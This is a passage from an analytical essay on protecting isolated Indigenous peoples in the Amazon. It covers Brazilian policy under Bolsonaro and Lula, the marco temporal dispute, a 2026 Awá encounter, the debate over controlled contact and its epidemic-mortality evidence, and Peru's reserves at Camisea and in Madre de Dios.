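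The Javari Valley gets most of the attention because it has the most groups, but Ribeiro doesn't regard its isolated peoples as the most vulnerable, since they still live in large continuous forests. He worries more about groups in the "arc of deforestation", the belt of ranching and farming along the southern and eastern edges of the Amazon, where some peoples have only a patch of forest between farms and roads. Isolated peoples' land may also become more valuable to outsiders. Gonçalves cites a survey by the public broadcaster's programme *Repórter Brasil*, which found that areas being considered for rare-earth and critical-mineral mining surrounded 80 per cent of the 55 records then confirmed or under study.

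### FUNAI under Bolsonaro

Jair Bolsonaro promised before his election not to demarcate another centimetre of Indigenous land, and he demarcated none as president from 2019 to 2022. In July 2019 his government put Marcelo Xavier in charge of FUNAI. Xavier was a federal police officer who had helped a congressional inquiry hostile to the agency. Pereira lost his post that October, weeks after coordinating an operation that destroyed dozens of illegal gold dredges.

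In February 2020 FUNAI appointed Ricardo Lopes Dias to run the isolated-peoples unit. He was an anthropologist and evangelical pastor who had spent about ten years as a missionary with the Missão Novas Tribos, which had approached the Zo'é in the 1980s. FUNAI first had to change its internal rules, which had reserved the job for career civil servants. Dias said he would respect the no-contact policy and not use the post to evangelise. His critics pointed out that the job gave him access to the locations of groups that missionaries had tried to reach for decades. An appeals judge suspended him in May, a higher court reinstated him in June, and the government removed him in November. There is no good evidence that he arranged a contact, but the unit spent most of a year in court over his appointment.

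In April 2020 Univaja, the union of the Javari Valley's Indigenous peoples, won a federal court order barring the Missão Novas Tribos and three named missionaries from the territory. The pandemic had made visits more dangerous than usual. Brasil de Fato reported that Opi and Coiab, which represents Indigenous organisations across the Brazilian Amazon, accused FUNAI of negligence and warned of a risk of genocide. For one area with isolated people, they wanted a health cordon, a plan for possible contact and systematic checks on who entered.

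FUNAI's staff were also in danger. In September 2019 a gunman in the border town of Tabatinga shot and killed Maxciel Pereira dos Santos, who had worked for the agency in the Javari Valley. A year later Rieli Franciscato, who led the protection front for the Uru-Eu-Wau-Wau territory in Rondônia, went to investigate a sighting of isolated people near farms. One of them killed him with an arrow to the chest. He had spent decades trying to protect the group, which had no way of telling him from an invader.

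Pereira, meanwhile, had taken leave from FUNAI because he could do more to enforce the government's policy from outside, although this left him without its protection. He went to work for Univaja, where he trained Indigenous patrols to record illegal fishing and hunting with phones and maps. On 5 June 2022 he was travelling down the Itaquaí River with Dom Phillips, a British journalist writing a book about how to save the Amazon, when both men were shot dead. A local fisherman confessed and led the police to the remains, and in 2024 the federal police accused the alleged boss of an illegal fishing business of ordering the murders.

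Less than three months later, FUNAI agents found the last man of the Tanaru land dead in his hammock, with macaw feathers around him. The police found no sign of violence. Attackers linked to ranching had probably killed the rest of his people by the mid-1990s. He lived alone on about 8,000 hectares of forest in Rondônia and dug deep holes inside his shelters, for reasons nobody learned. After several attempts to approach him, including one in which he wounded a FUNAI worker with an arrow, the agency left him tools and seeds and kept its distance.

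This case is hard to score. Brazil kept ranchers out of valuable land for years for the sake of one man who wanted nothing to do with the country, which is an unusually pure example of restraint. But the protection came only after everyone he knew had been killed, and it depended on his being alive. After he died, ranchers claimed the land, while prosecutors and Indigenous organisations wanted it kept as a memorial.

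*Brazilian Amazon indigenous territories under deforestation pressure* (Silva-Junior et al., 2023) used official satellite maps of deforestation from 2013 to 2021 to compare land inside and outside Indigenous territories. Deforestation inside the territories was 195 per cent higher in 2019–2021 than in 2013–2018, and it reached 30 per cent farther in from the borders. This deeper reach is especially worrying for isolated peoples, who tend to live in the interior. The timing fits a collapse in enforcement under Bolsonaro, but commodity prices and credit also affect clearing. The study can't separate these causes or single out the territories where uncontacted groups live.

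### Lawsuits and patrols

Indigenous organisations led most of the resistance. In 2020 Apib, the national federation, filed ADPF 709 in the Supreme Court. An ADPF is a lawsuit alleging that the state has breached a fundamental rule of the Constitution, and this was the first one the court had accepted from an Indigenous organisation. That July, Justice Luís Roberto Barroso ordered the government to set up health barriers around lands with isolated and recently contacted peoples. The full court upheld his decision the next month.

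Barroso later ordered the government to remove intruders from seven territories, including Arariboia, Yanomami and Uru-Eu-Wau-Wau. The removals have been slow and sometimes incomplete. *Situação fundiária em áreas limítrofes à Terra Indígena Uru-Eu-Wau-Wau (RO)*, a statement by the federal land-reform agency Incra, explains that the removal plan for that territory must go ahead at once except in a contested border area, where a mediation commission is involved. Some of the settlers there hold papers that the federal government gave them decades ago, so it has promised the same land to two groups and can't simply send in the police.

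In 2022 Apib brought a second case, ADPF 991, about isolated peoples. That November Justice Edson Fachin ordered the government to keep renewing every land-use restriction before it expired until the land was demarcated, and to produce a plan for protecting all isolated peoples' territories. The ruling addressed what had happened at Ituna-Itatá. FUNAI could still do its job badly, but it could no longer let a restriction expire without defying the Supreme Court.

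The Guajajara of Arariboia had started enforcing the law themselves. Their patrols, the Forest Guardians, had about 100 volunteers when National Geographic's *Las últimas tribus del Amazonas* followed them in 2018. They rode battered motorcycles and carried a few machetes, a single-shot rifle and a homemade pistol. They set fire to loggers' trucks, confiscated chainsaws and guns, and sent the crews home. Leaders received constant death threats, and some used false names. Three patrol members were murdered within about a month in 2016, and gunmen shot and killed another Guardian, Paulo Paulino Guajajara, in November 2019.

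The Guardians are protecting their own forest and water as well as the isolated Awá who share the territory, which has probably helped the patrols last. But some of these volunteers died doing a job that the Constitution gives to the federal government.

Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva took office in January 2023 and reversed much of Bolsonaro's policy. The changes included a new Ministry of Indigenous Peoples under an Indigenous leader, an Indigenous woman as president of FUNAI, and Indigenous people in senior posts at FUNAI and the Indigenous health service, according to the government's gov.br summary of its replies to Apib. The ministry's first head, Sônia Guajajara, came from Arariboia. Federal forces began expelling gold miners from the Yanomami territory in February 2023, though some miners later returned. In early 2025, federal agencies ran an operation against intruders in Arariboia.

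The new Ministério dos Povos Indígenas drew up a protection plan for the Javari Valley that also involves FUNAI and the Amazonas state military police. The ministry's *Segundo Relatório de Execução do Plano de Proteção Territorial* (2025) reports on the plan and counts enforcement operations from 2023 to 2025. These are the government's own results, and the number of patrols or seizures is weak evidence of whether intruders stayed away. But the state had returned to a region where Indigenous patrols had been doing much of the state's work.

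### The "time limit" and Law 14.701

Much of Congress wanted fewer Indigenous lands, whoever was president. Its main proposal was the *marco temporal*, or time limit, a doctrine under which Indigenous peoples can claim only land they occupied or were actively disputing on 5 October 1988, when the Constitution took effect. Supporters say a fixed date gives legal certainty to farmers, some of whom bought their land in good faith and have worked it for generations. Opponents say it rewards those who drove Indigenous peoples off their land before 1988.

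In the 1970s FUNAI captured some of the Avá-Canoeiro of the Araguaia and moved them to another people's land. At one point only five were left. *Nota técnica sobre decisão judicial de novembro de 2022* (Rodrigues and Ferraz, 2022) reports that there are now more than 30, and that they are still trying to get their territory of Taego Ãwa demarcated. In 2019 a federal judge told them they were a people in extinction. Under a strict time limit, the state's own decision to remove them would count against their claim.

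Isolated peoples face an extra difficulty, because someone would have to prove where they were on a particular day in October 1988. At the time, FUNAI had not heard of many of the groups now in its records. Nomadic groups may have used a large area without being in any given part of it that month, and a group that had just fled gunmen might have been somewhere else.

The Supreme Court rejected the time limit on 21 September 2023. Six days later the Senate passed a bill to write it into law. One clause required the state to avoid contact with isolated peoples as far as possible, but allowed it for medical help or to "mediate state action of public utility". That phrase could cover a road or a dam. Private organisations under contract to the state could take part in the contact, with FUNAI as intermediary. The clause would have revived the 1970s practice of sending agents to contact people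 who lived in the path of public works.

In October Lula vetoed the time limit, the contact clause and many other provisions, and signed the rest as Law 14.701. In December Congress overrode most of his vetoes and restored the time limit. Congress was hostile to new Indigenous lands, but it let the veto of the contact clause stand and so did not legalise contact for public works.

But an isolated people can catch viruses from road crews even if the state sends no one to contact them. Another provision that Congress restored allowed the government to build military bases and strategic roads on Indigenous land without consulting the inhabitants.

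The Supreme Court spent much of 2024 and 2025 on a conciliation process between landowners, the government and Indigenous representatives, which Apib left early. In December 2025 the Senate approved a constitutional amendment that would establish the time limit, and days later the Court struck down the version in Law 14.701. The amendment still needed the lower house's approval. It would be harder for the judges to overturn than the law, though they could hold that it violates rights that no amendment may abolish. Indigenous people protested again in Brasília in 2026. Porantim (2026), the newspaper of the Indigenist Missionary Council, reported their complaint that delays over land were worsening violence and damaging health, schooling and food supplies.

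### The Awá encounter of November 2026

Arariboia covers more than 413,000 hectares of Maranhão. Pasture surrounds it, and illegal logging and fires are frequent. Caraota Digital's *Estas son las imágenes que sorprendieron en redes sociales en Brasil* (2026) reports that the Instituto Socioambiental, a Brazilian research organisation, put the territory's isolated Awá population at a minimum of about 60 for 2019. An older Survival International estimate is 100.

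People first noticed the group on Sunday 15 November, according to Coapima, which represents Maranhão's Indigenous peoples. The next morning men, women and children stood at the edge of the trees near the Guajajara village of Tawari, and residents filmed them. El Pingüino's *Grupo de indígenas awá en aislamiento voluntario sale de la selva* (2026) describes men holding bows and arrows upright without aiming them, while women and at least two children stood behind them, watching. After a little over a minute some of the Awá held out their arms, spoke, and took food and utensils.

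Olímpio Santos Guajajara, who heads the Guardians' association, told Superinteressante that the visitors tried to communicate but neither side understood the other's language. The group went back into the forest and reappeared near villages on Tuesday morning. Brazilian media reported about 15 people, and the ministry's preliminary figure was around 20.

FUNAI confirmed that it already knew of the group, number 41 in its register of isolated peoples, and that a specialised team monitored it. The government set up an emergency group to coordinate the response and restricted access to the area. According to Diario de Pernambuco's *Indígenas isolados há décadas aparecem em aldeia no MA pela 1ª vez* (2026), Arariboia's chiefs and residents had asked for a ban on entry by authorities and organisations as well. The ministry cautioned that a brief approach does not necessarily mean a group has given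 up its isolation.

Coapima passed on residents' reports of marked weight loss, especially among children and old people, and warned about disease. Caroline Pearce, Survival International's director, called the visit a troubling sign of what invasions do to people who can otherwise feed themselves. Her colleague Sarah Shenker told ABC News' *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous people in Brazil raises concerns over safety* (2026) that the pictures could help counter people who deny that isolated groups exist, but that she would rather the Awá had stayed out of sight. IBTimes UK's *'Troubling' Sign as Isolated Awá Seek Yams in Rare Contact* (2026) reported that the Guardians had asked for the footage to be published. In a statement quoted by Popular Science, the Guardians demanded that the authorities act immediately to ensure "what the Awá believe is best for them".

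Nobody has established why the Awá came. Residents described them as thin, which some foreign reports turned into severe malnutrition, but doctors had not published any such diagnosis. Digi24's *Awa, un trib amazonian izolat, a luat contact cu lumea*, which draws on The Times, lists three possible reasons: food, safety from a threat, or help for someone who was ill. One woman was heavily pregnant. The group may also have wanted tools. The length of the visit is also uncertain, since Digi24 reports that it lasted several hours and most other reports call it brief.

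The theory that intruders drove them out is plausible, partly because something similar had happened elsewhere in Maranhão. In the mid-2010s loggers surrounded two Awá sisters, Jakarewyj and Amakaria, and Jakarewyj's son Irahoa. The family had been on the run for years, and Irahoa said the chainsaws terrified them. The sisters also caught influenza and tuberculosis, and the illness and the loggers together forced the family into contact with settled Awá. A helicopter took the two women, close to death, to São Luís for treatment. After recovering, they returned to the forest and apparently covered their tracks, according to Amazonas Agora's *Jornada extraordinária*. That family could talk to the people who took them in, but when National Geographic visited Arariboia, no settled Awá lived nearby to interpret in an encounter like the one at Tawari.

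On 20 November, Survival International's Brazilian branch said some Awá were still interacting with the Guajajara (Metrotoday, *Gli Awá chiedono cibo, il Brasile attiva la protezione sanitaria*, 2026). Health workers were in the area, but any Awá who caught a virus at the village could carry it home before showing symptoms, as the Arara had done in 1981.

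## Is it good for isolated peoples to be left alone?

Brazil's policy assumes that isolated peoples are usually safer without contact. In a June 2015 editorial in *Science*, the American anthropologists Robert Walker and Kim Hill argued that this assumption was often wrong, and that governments should contact isolated groups before less careful outsiders did. Hill knew the dangers of contact, having worked with hunter-gatherers for nearly thirty years and been present soon after several first contacts.

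ASU News' *Controlled contact key to protecting isolated tribes* describes a proposal to replace the "leave them alone" policy with controlled contact. Doctors and cultural translators would stay on site for at least a year, with enough food and supplies and a reliable way to monitor people's health.

The argument for contact has three independent premises. The first is that small isolated groups may die out, because they have few marriage partners and a single epidemic can kill most of them. The second is that loggers, miners and drug smugglers will reach them sooner or later, so the choice is between contact with doctors and contact without them. The third is that people stay hidden mainly because they fear outsiders will kill or enslave them, and would probably come out if they knew this would not happen. Someone could accept that intruders are coming and still conclude that the government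 should keep them out.

### Is contact still so deadly?

*Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) collects accounts of 117 epidemics that killed more than 11,000 people in 59 Indigenous societies between 1875 and 2008. In a typical case, 32 of 180 people (18 per cent) died within a year, but death rates ranged from under 1 per cent to 97 per cent. Three-quarters of the records were of measles, influenza or malaria.

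The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which the death rate depends on the calendar year and on the time since a society's first lasting peaceful contact. In this model, the expected death rate halves with about every 43 years on the calendar and about every 22 years since contact. The model gives a death rate of 24 per cent for a contact in 1963 and 10 per cent for one in 2015.

That would still mean ten deaths in a village of a hundred, probably with more epidemics to come. The prediction is also rather shaky. The latest first contact in the sample took place in 1987, so the figure for 2015 extends the trend almost thirty years beyond that. The researchers found only four epidemics after 2000, and although all had death rates under 5 per cent, they are weak evidence about first contacts. Two were outbreaks of hepatitis, which kills few of those it infects, and all four struck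 societies that had been in contact for more than a decade. The sample also leaves out some missionary contacts that killed many people, including the one with the Zo'é, because nobody had documented the deaths well.

Calendar year alone accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in death rates. Hill thinks medical care matters most, and he has seen it work. In 1978 missionaries and anthropologists gave antibiotics and food to a newly contacted band of 25 Aché in Paraguay, and only one of them died from the contact. The following year a missionary family contacted another Aché group, of 35 people, and stayed for decades. No one in that group died from the contact.

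Other missionaries looked after the Yora of Peru for up to six months and then took a furlough. Dozens of people died within a few weeks. In 1975 many people died in an Aché community when Catholic missionaries went on holiday after caring for them for a year.

These cases are good evidence that nursing saves lives, but they also show how easily controlled contact could fail. A team that stayed for a year, the minimum in the editorial's plan, might leave just before the next epidemic. Walker and colleagues accept that safe contact needs people who will stay for years or even decades.

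FUNAI has had successes too. *Isolados e ilhados* (Arisi and Milanez, 2017) quotes Wellington Figueiredo, the sertanista who found the Arara lying sick in 1981. He recalled that FUNAI applied the lessons of that disaster when it contacted 119 Parakanã, only one of whom died, from a snakebite. So Brazil's agents had shown that contact without an epidemic was possible before they helped persuade the state to stop making contact.

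### Are small groups dying out?

*Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America* (Hamilton, Walker and Kesler, 2014) uses census records for 238 surviving Indigenous populations in Brazil. All of them had lost many people during or shortly after contact, but most were growing again within ten years. Annual growth then averaged nearly 4 per cent, enough to double a population in about eighteen years. One reason is that epidemics mostly kill infants and old people, so many survivors are of childbearing age. Hamilton and his colleagues also estimated extinction risk for groups of different sizes, and found that even a recently contacted group of about 50 had reasonable prospects of survival.

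A study of surviving populations leaves out every people that died out after contact, so a government can't use it to estimate how likely the next group is to recover. It does show that a small population can grow quickly once the worst epidemics are over, which is encouraging for groups that have already been through them.

*Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?* (Walker, Kesler and Hill, 2016) used satellite images to track the village clearings and gardens of eight isolated groups, in most cases from 2001 or 2002 to 2014. More cleared land suggests more people, and the paper assumed about nine people per hectare. One group in Acre had cleared around 50 hectares, had perhaps 400 members and was clearly growing. It was also the only group known to come out and shoot arrows at passing aircraft instead of hiding. The other seven had each cleared between 2.6 and 13.3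 hectares, which implies at most about 120 people per group, and the paper classed all seven as critically endangered.

The images are better evidence that these groups are small than that they are dying out. For six of the eight, the researchers found no clear trend. One of the seven endangered groups, in Ecuador, was clearing slightly more land each year, though it remained tiny. Satellites also can't distinguish a shrinking group from one that has given up gardening to move around and avoid intruders, which the researchers think only small groups do. The eight were not a random sample of the fifty or more isolated groups in the region, since all were gardeners whose villages outsiders had already located.

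At nine people per hectare, three of the seven endangered groups would have had more than 50 members. Size alone would not doom these three if the estimate for recently contacted groups also applied to isolated ones. The greater danger seems to come from their surroundings, such as nearby miners or the loss of related villages where they could find spouses.

Walker and colleagues take these dangers into account. They point out that Indigenous populations in twentieth-century Brazil had on average been over five times larger than they were when lasting peaceful contact began. If so, many of the deaths occurred during years of raids and chance encounters, when a people might still have counted as isolated. This is a serious problem for the view that isolation is safe, but it is also a reason to keep raiders out.

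### Who would provide the care?

Survival International (2015) called the editorial "dangerous and misleading" and objected that many people had died as a result of the contacts it cited as evidence that contact could be safe. Stephen Corry, then Survival's director, added in *Defending tribes' right to remain uncontacted* (2015) that Brazil had already tried contact missions for decades, with terrible results. The following year, 18 specialists signed an open letter from FUNAI rejecting the claim that isolation was not viable in the long term, as Jo Griffin reported for the Thomson Reuters Foundation.

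Indigenous organisations from across South America told Hill and Walker that their plan was "both dangerous and illegal", according to Common Dreams (2016). Forest Peoples Programme's *Controlled contact or leave them alone?* quotes a statement in which Indigenous federations in Peru accused the two anthropologists of thinking they should have the final say on how Indigenous peoples live.

A further, practical objection came from Conrad Feather, who worked for the British organisation Forest Peoples Programme. He argued in a letter to *Science* that oil companies, loggers and governments would take over any programme of controlled contact because they wanted the land. In *Isolated tribes*, Feather (2015) pointed out that Peru had opened about a third of the Yora's protected area to gas extraction while its official policy was to leave isolated peoples alone. A government that breaks a rule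 against entry would find a policy of planned entry even easier to abuse.

Brazil's record gives some support to this worry. Jabur (2021), in *Una política «a medio camino»*, describes the country's policy for recently contacted peoples as only half developed. After 1987, specialised FUNAI teams looked after the Korubo and a few other peoples. Some Awá, Arara and Yanomami groups also had dedicated help at first, but FUNAI later abandoned it and left them to regional offices that had no common guidelines.

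FUNAI was also short of money. In 2014 the government approved a fifth of what the agency had requested for finding and protecting isolated groups, according to Pulitzer Center. FUNAI had two of the 14 specialised field teams it said it needed, and half of the 30 posts. The same government seems unlikely to have kept doctors in the forest for twenty years. But guard posts and patrols also cost money every year, and they were underfunded too, so a country too poor or unwilling to run a good contact may also fail to protect the land.

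### Fear and consent

An isolated people cannot formally consent to contact, so both sides try to infer what it wants. Defenders of no-contact usually treat avoidance as a refusal. In their editorial, Walker and Hill thought it "unlikely" that isolated tribes "would choose isolation if they had full information", that is, if they knew that contact would not lead to massacre and enslavement.

Walker and colleagues base their view on what people said after contact. They report that everyone they interviewed agreed that fear of extermination and slavery was the main reason for staying isolated, and that people wanted steel axes and machetes, new ideas and trade. This testimony deserves a lot of weight, because most people who talk about what isolated groups want have never been in one. But the interviews leave out anyone who died after contact and anyone still hiding. People may also be reluctant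 to tell a visitor that they regret contact if they now depend on outsiders for medicine.

A choice to stay isolated may still be right even if it is made out of fear. Someone who avoids a road because of bandits has still decided to avoid it, and whether anyone should talk him out of it depends on whether the bandits are there. For many isolated groups, the danger is real. The Truthout opinion piece *Uncontacted Tribes Don't Need the Protection of Western Anthropologists* adds that fully informing these groups would mean telling them about disease, the main killer after contact, and the theft of land. John Bodley, an anthropologist whose letter appeared beside Feather's in *Science*, warned that contact could mean joining the global poor.

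Jabur agrees with Amorim, another Brazilian researcher, that the state should recognise a group's decision to stay away whatever its reasons, since outsiders are mostly guessing at them. This is a sensible rule for officials, who might otherwise dismiss any group they wanted to move as merely frightened. But it overlooks the fact that a family running from loggers has not turned down vaccines. Nobody has offered it any, and nobody could without getting close enough to spread disease.

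The best argument for waiting is that an isolated group can usually seek contact later. The hungry young man at Mamoriá Grande, for example, walked to a house and asked for a light. A group that regrets contact may be able to return to the forest, as the two Awá sisters did, but it cannot undo the deaths contact caused. Waiting makes less sense if the group will probably die out before it asks for help, so the dispute over consent depends partly on how well small groups are surviving, which is unsettled.

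Another question is who should represent people who refuse contact with the state. Arisi and Milanez argue that FUNAI has in practice represented isolated peoples without their permission, even though it is part of a state that finances many of the projects threatening them.

### The people of the Xinane River

FUNAI abandoned its post on the Xinane River in Acre, near the border with Peru, in 2011 after heavily armed drug traffickers surrounded it. The group that came out of isolation in 2014 later told interpreters that non-Indigenous men had attacked them on the Peruvian side of the border. Walker and colleagues noticed afterwards that the group's cleared land had been shrinking since 2008, so satellite monitoring might have given some warning.

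That June young men from the group spent several days watching Simpatia, a village of about 70 Ashaninka people, and calling to one another with bird and animal sounds. On 13 June four of them entered the village and took machetes, pots and clothing while the frightened villagers hid. The schoolteacher radioed FUNAI, but its team did not arrive until 26 June. Three days later seven of the men appeared across the river and some waded over. In a video described by Arisi and Milanez, the Ashaninka offer the visitors a bunch of bananas while FUNAI staff in underpants stand behind them, shouting in Spanish.

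Some of the visitors were coughing by the next day, but the first doctor did not fly in until 6 July, more than three weeks after the men first took clothes from the village. At the end of July, after all seven had recovered, 34 men, women and children from the group began arriving at the abandoned FUNAI post for vaccinations.

Blood tests suggested that the group had not been completely isolated. *Better alone than in bad company* reports that one of the 15 people tested, a teenager, had measles antibodies, possibly from an earlier encounter with the disease. The group also described several deaths from gunshots and from illnesses with fever and cough, and these deaths seem to have driven them to seek contact.

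Hill and Walker were therefore right about this group in one respect, since violence and probably disease had reached it before any government doctor did. Their critics can reply that the state had abandoned its guard post and might have prevented some of this harm by keeping it staffed. Nobody died after the contact, largely because the virus was mild.

### The Korubo and the Matis

The dispute looks different to Indigenous peoples who live beside an isolated group. In the Javari Valley, the Matis have known the Korubo for generations. Matis men kidnapped two Korubo girls, probably in the 1930s, and some Matis are descended from them. When Possuelo contacted one Korubo clan in 1996, Matis interpreters made the meeting possible because the two languages are close. The Matis knew that contact could be deadly. An estimated two-thirds of them had died after FUNAI contacted them between 1976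 and 1978, while it was helping the state oil company Petrobras explore the valley.

Most of the Korubo remained isolated. Makë Turu, the coordinator of the Matis association, said the clan contacted in 1996 later ran short of women and attacked isolated Korubo on the Coari River to find wives. He said the attack scattered those Korubo towards Todowak, a village the Matis had founded when they returned to land they had left after their own contact. On 5 December 2014 a group of Korubo killed two Matis brothers there, one of them a health worker. The Matis retaliated and killed at least eight Korubo, according to FUNAI.

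If Makë Turu is right, contact with one clan helped start a conflict that killed people in other groups eighteen years later. Those deaths would not appear in any study of epidemics. FUNAI instead described the fighting as part of a long history of conflict between the two peoples. Both explanations may be partly true, since the kidnappings and the later movements of people both happened.

In September and October 2015 the Matis made contact with 21 isolated Korubo. FUNAI accused the Matis of coercion and of seizing children. It also complained that they had entered the camp where health workers were trying to keep the Korubo in quarantine. Matis leaders disputed FUNAI's account. Early in 2016 Indigenous protesters occupied FUNAI's office in the town of Atalaia do Norte, expelled the local coordinator and demanded a say in decisions about their territory and their neighbours.

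Arisi and Milanez largely take the Matis' side. They argue that FUNAI ignored the Matis' appeals for talks throughout 2015, and that some officials used the label "recently contacted" to stop the Matis moving back to their old rivers. In their view, the state imagined the Korubo as people outside history, even though the Korubo had relatives, enemies and trading partners nearby. Isolation had not kept out disease either, since another Korubo group, first met by Kanamari villagers in 2014, already had influenza and malaria.

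The criticism is persuasive about FUNAI's neglect of local knowledge. But Arisi and Milanez wrote partly because the Matis had asked them to make their complaints public, and the isolated Korubo had no association to issue statements for them. The Matis knew more about the Korubo than anyone in Brasília did, but they had also just killed several Korubo, so FUNAI's coordinator made a fair point when he said that one people's autonomy must never override another's.

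Bruno Pereira's 2019 expedition, which the contacted Korubo and the Matis had requested, tried to deal with both problems. According to Jabur, recently contacted people took part in the discussions, the planning and the contact itself. A request from relatives is probably as close to consent as anyone could get in advance, although the Korubo who were still isolated had not made the request themselves.

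*Better alone than in bad company* reports no deaths or epidemics in the contacts of 2014, 2015 and 2019. This is better evidence for controlled contact than the trend in older epidemics, and it comes from health workers who defend the no-contact policy. But the essay appeared only a year after the last expedition, and the Matis kept dying for years after their contact. The result also leaves out the killings that preceded the 2015 contact. The Korubo had a permanent FUNAI base nearby and relatives who could interpret, which many other isolated groups lack.

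### What would settle the dispute

By 2016 Walker and Hill's position was narrower than their critics' replies suggested. With Kesler, they recommended leaving any growing group alone and watching it from a distance. They favoured contacting a group that was not growing only if the government could organise the contact well. If it could not, or if the people refused peaceful contact, they wanted the land better protected. Feather agreed that isolated peoples had little chance unless protection improved drastically, and he wanted trained medical teams nearby in case a group came out of isolation. The two sides still disagree mainly about who should initiate contact when a small group is not growing.

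Researchers could use more satellite images to compare small groups on well-guarded land with similar groups on land that intruders have entered. If only the guarded groups grew, governments would have good reason to spend money on guards. If neither set of groups grew, Hill and Walker's worry about isolation itself would look much better founded. Governments could also record every death for at least ten years after each contact, including accidental contacts and violence between neighbouring peoples.

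Someone with no stake in the argument could also ask the people of the Xinane and the Korubo whether they wish FUNAI had come earlier, later or not at all. Their answers would be better evidence of what people who are still isolated might want than most of the 2015 debate was, but neither group could consent on those people's behalf.

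## Peru and Ecuador: protection that gives way to timber, gas and oil

The people of the Xinane River said that outsiders had attacked them on the Peruvian side of the border, although Peruvian law had protected isolated peoples since 2006. Peru and Ecuador both adopted the no-contact principle, for which Brazil's rule was the regional model, and closed land to outsiders to protect isolated peoples. But each government also kept a way to reach valuable timber, gas or oil.

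### Peru's law and its exception

Peru's Law 28736, available in the Congreso de la República's *Ley para la protección de pueblos indígenas u originarios* (2023), has only nine articles. It counts a people as isolated even if they once had lasting relations with the rest of Peru and then broke them off. The state must keep strangers off the people's land and respect their decision about dealing with outsiders. Only state agents may enter a reserve, for reasons such as an epidemic, illegal activity, pollution or a threat to national security.

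To create a reserve, the government must issue two decrees, each of which needs a study. For the first, a commission that includes officials, the national ombudsman and two university anthropologists must prove that the group exists, estimate its size and identify where it lives, which is difficult because nobody may approach the group. The second study, for the reserve itself, must include the views of several ministries, such as agriculture and energy and mines, so officials whose job is to promote drilling and mining have a say in whether to close the land to both.

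Peruvian law also gives isolated peoples a weaker claim to land than Brazil's Constitution does. The state recognises that they possess their land, but it guarantees their ownership only once they settle in one place. That condition is odd, because they may keep moving to avoid loggers. Each reserve has a fixed term, which the government can renew as often as necessary.

Inside a reserve, Article 5 bans new settlements and any activities other than the inhabitants' customary ones. Clause (c) forbids officials to grant rights over natural resources, with two exceptions. A company may extract them by methods that do not affect the inhabitants' rights, if an environmental study allows it. And where exploiting a resource is a "public necessity" for the state, officials are to proceed "according to law". The clause does not define public necessity or set a level of danger to the inhabitants above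 which extraction is banned.

Peru's exception lets the state weigh its need for revenue against the safety of people who cannot object. It isn't surprising that Peru wanted an exception of some kind, since few governments would promise never to touch a gas field that could supply the whole country.

### Camisea and the Nahua

Peru was extracting gas from a reserve for isolated peoples before it passed the law. Shell discovered the Camisea gas fields under rainforest in the south-east of the country in the 1980s. The Nahua, also called the Yora, lived in isolation in the region and attacked people who entered their land. In 1984 loggers captured several of them and took them to the town of Sepahua. The captives carried a respiratory infection home, and roughly half of the Nahua died over the next few years. Shell's critics say its exploration trails had made it easier for the loggers to get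 in.

The government set aside a reserve for the Nahua and their neighbours, but did it carelessly. Peru's ombudsman (Defensoría del Pueblo, 2005) found that the original 1988 map had no geographic reference, so nobody could be sure where the boundaries ran. At the ombudsman's request, the natural resources agency took the reserve's land out of logging concessions in 2004. The ombudsman also found that Lot 88, the main Camisea gas block, overlapped the reserve and that the overlap had violated the rights of the isolated people inside, but the government kept the block.

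The same ombudsman got loggers out of the reserve but not the gas companies. The value of the gas was probably the main reason, but the companies also had a contract from 2000 and were building a pipeline, so the government would have faced large compensation claims if it had cancelled the project. Gas from Camisea began to reach Lima in 2004.

A decree that predates the 2006 law (Law 28736) was meant to reconcile the reserve with gas extraction. DAR (2020), a Peruvian environmental-law organisation, quotes a provision that lets companies keep their existing rights if they use them with the greatest consideration for the inhabitants. DAR argues that the decree otherwise gave the land absolute protection and therefore conflicts with the 2006 law's public-necessity clause. The state can license new extraction in the reserve only if the clause prevails over the decree. AIDESEP (2022), the main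 federation of Indigenous peoples in the Peruvian Amazon, also argued that the clause should not apply there.

In January 2014 Peru's government approved more drilling in the part of Lot 88 that lies inside the reserve. By June 2019 a case about the reserve was before the country's Constitutional Court. DAR, DPLF and HRREC, organisations from Peru, the United States and Canada, submitted a joint brief, *Amicus curiae relativo a los derechos de los pueblos indígenas* (2019), on the rights of the reserve's isolated and recently contacted peoples.

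Camisea supplies most of Peru's natural gas, and power stations that burn the gas generate a large share of the country's electricity. Millions of people on the coast have benefited, many of them poor, and the project has as strong a claim as any to count as a public necessity. But the people inside the reserve bore most of the risk, and the state that judged the risk acceptable also collected the royalties.

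### The Mashco Piro and the logging companies

In late June 2024 more than 50 Mashco Piro appeared on a riverbank near Monte Salvado, a Yine village in the Madre de Dios region, and another 17 appeared near the village of Puerto Nuevo. Exitosa Noticias' *Captan a decenas de indígenas Mashco Piro cerca de concesiones madereras* (2026) gives these counts and reports that FENAMAD, the region's Indigenous federation, blamed the appearances on roads and other works built by the logging company Maderera Canales Tahuamanu. This is plausible but hard to prove from a sighting, because the Mashco Piro also come to the river beaches in the dry season to collect turtle eggs.

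A month later the Mashco Piro attacked loggers with bows and arrows at an illegal camp on the Pariamanu River, injuring at least one. The camp was outside the existing reserve but on land the government recognises as Mashco Piro territory, according to *Avatar real, cu răniți și violențe, în jungla amazoniană*, a story by the Romanian outlet Fanatik based on reporting in The Guardian. AP's *Peru's move to reconsider protections for uncontacted Mashco Piro raises fears* reports that at least two loggers died in violent encounters in 2024, and that nobody knows whether any Mashco Piro died. In August 2022 arrows killed one logger and wounded another while they were fishing near Canales Tahuamanu's concession.

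The company has held that concession since 2002, the year the government created the Madre de Dios Territorial Reserve, which covers about 830,000 hectares. FENAMAD had been giving the state evidence of the Mashco Piro's presence since 1999, including in forests that officials later opened to logging. In EFE's *Acusan a Perú ante Corte IDH de vulnerar el espacio de indígenas* (2026), FENAMAD complains that the reserve took in only 34 per cent of the area identified as the territory of isolated peoples. If that figure is right, the whole area would be about 2.4 million hectares.

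The state drew the reserve's boundary so that the concessions lay outside it. The strict rules of Law 28736 apply only inside a reserve, so the state could allow this logging without using the public-necessity clause.

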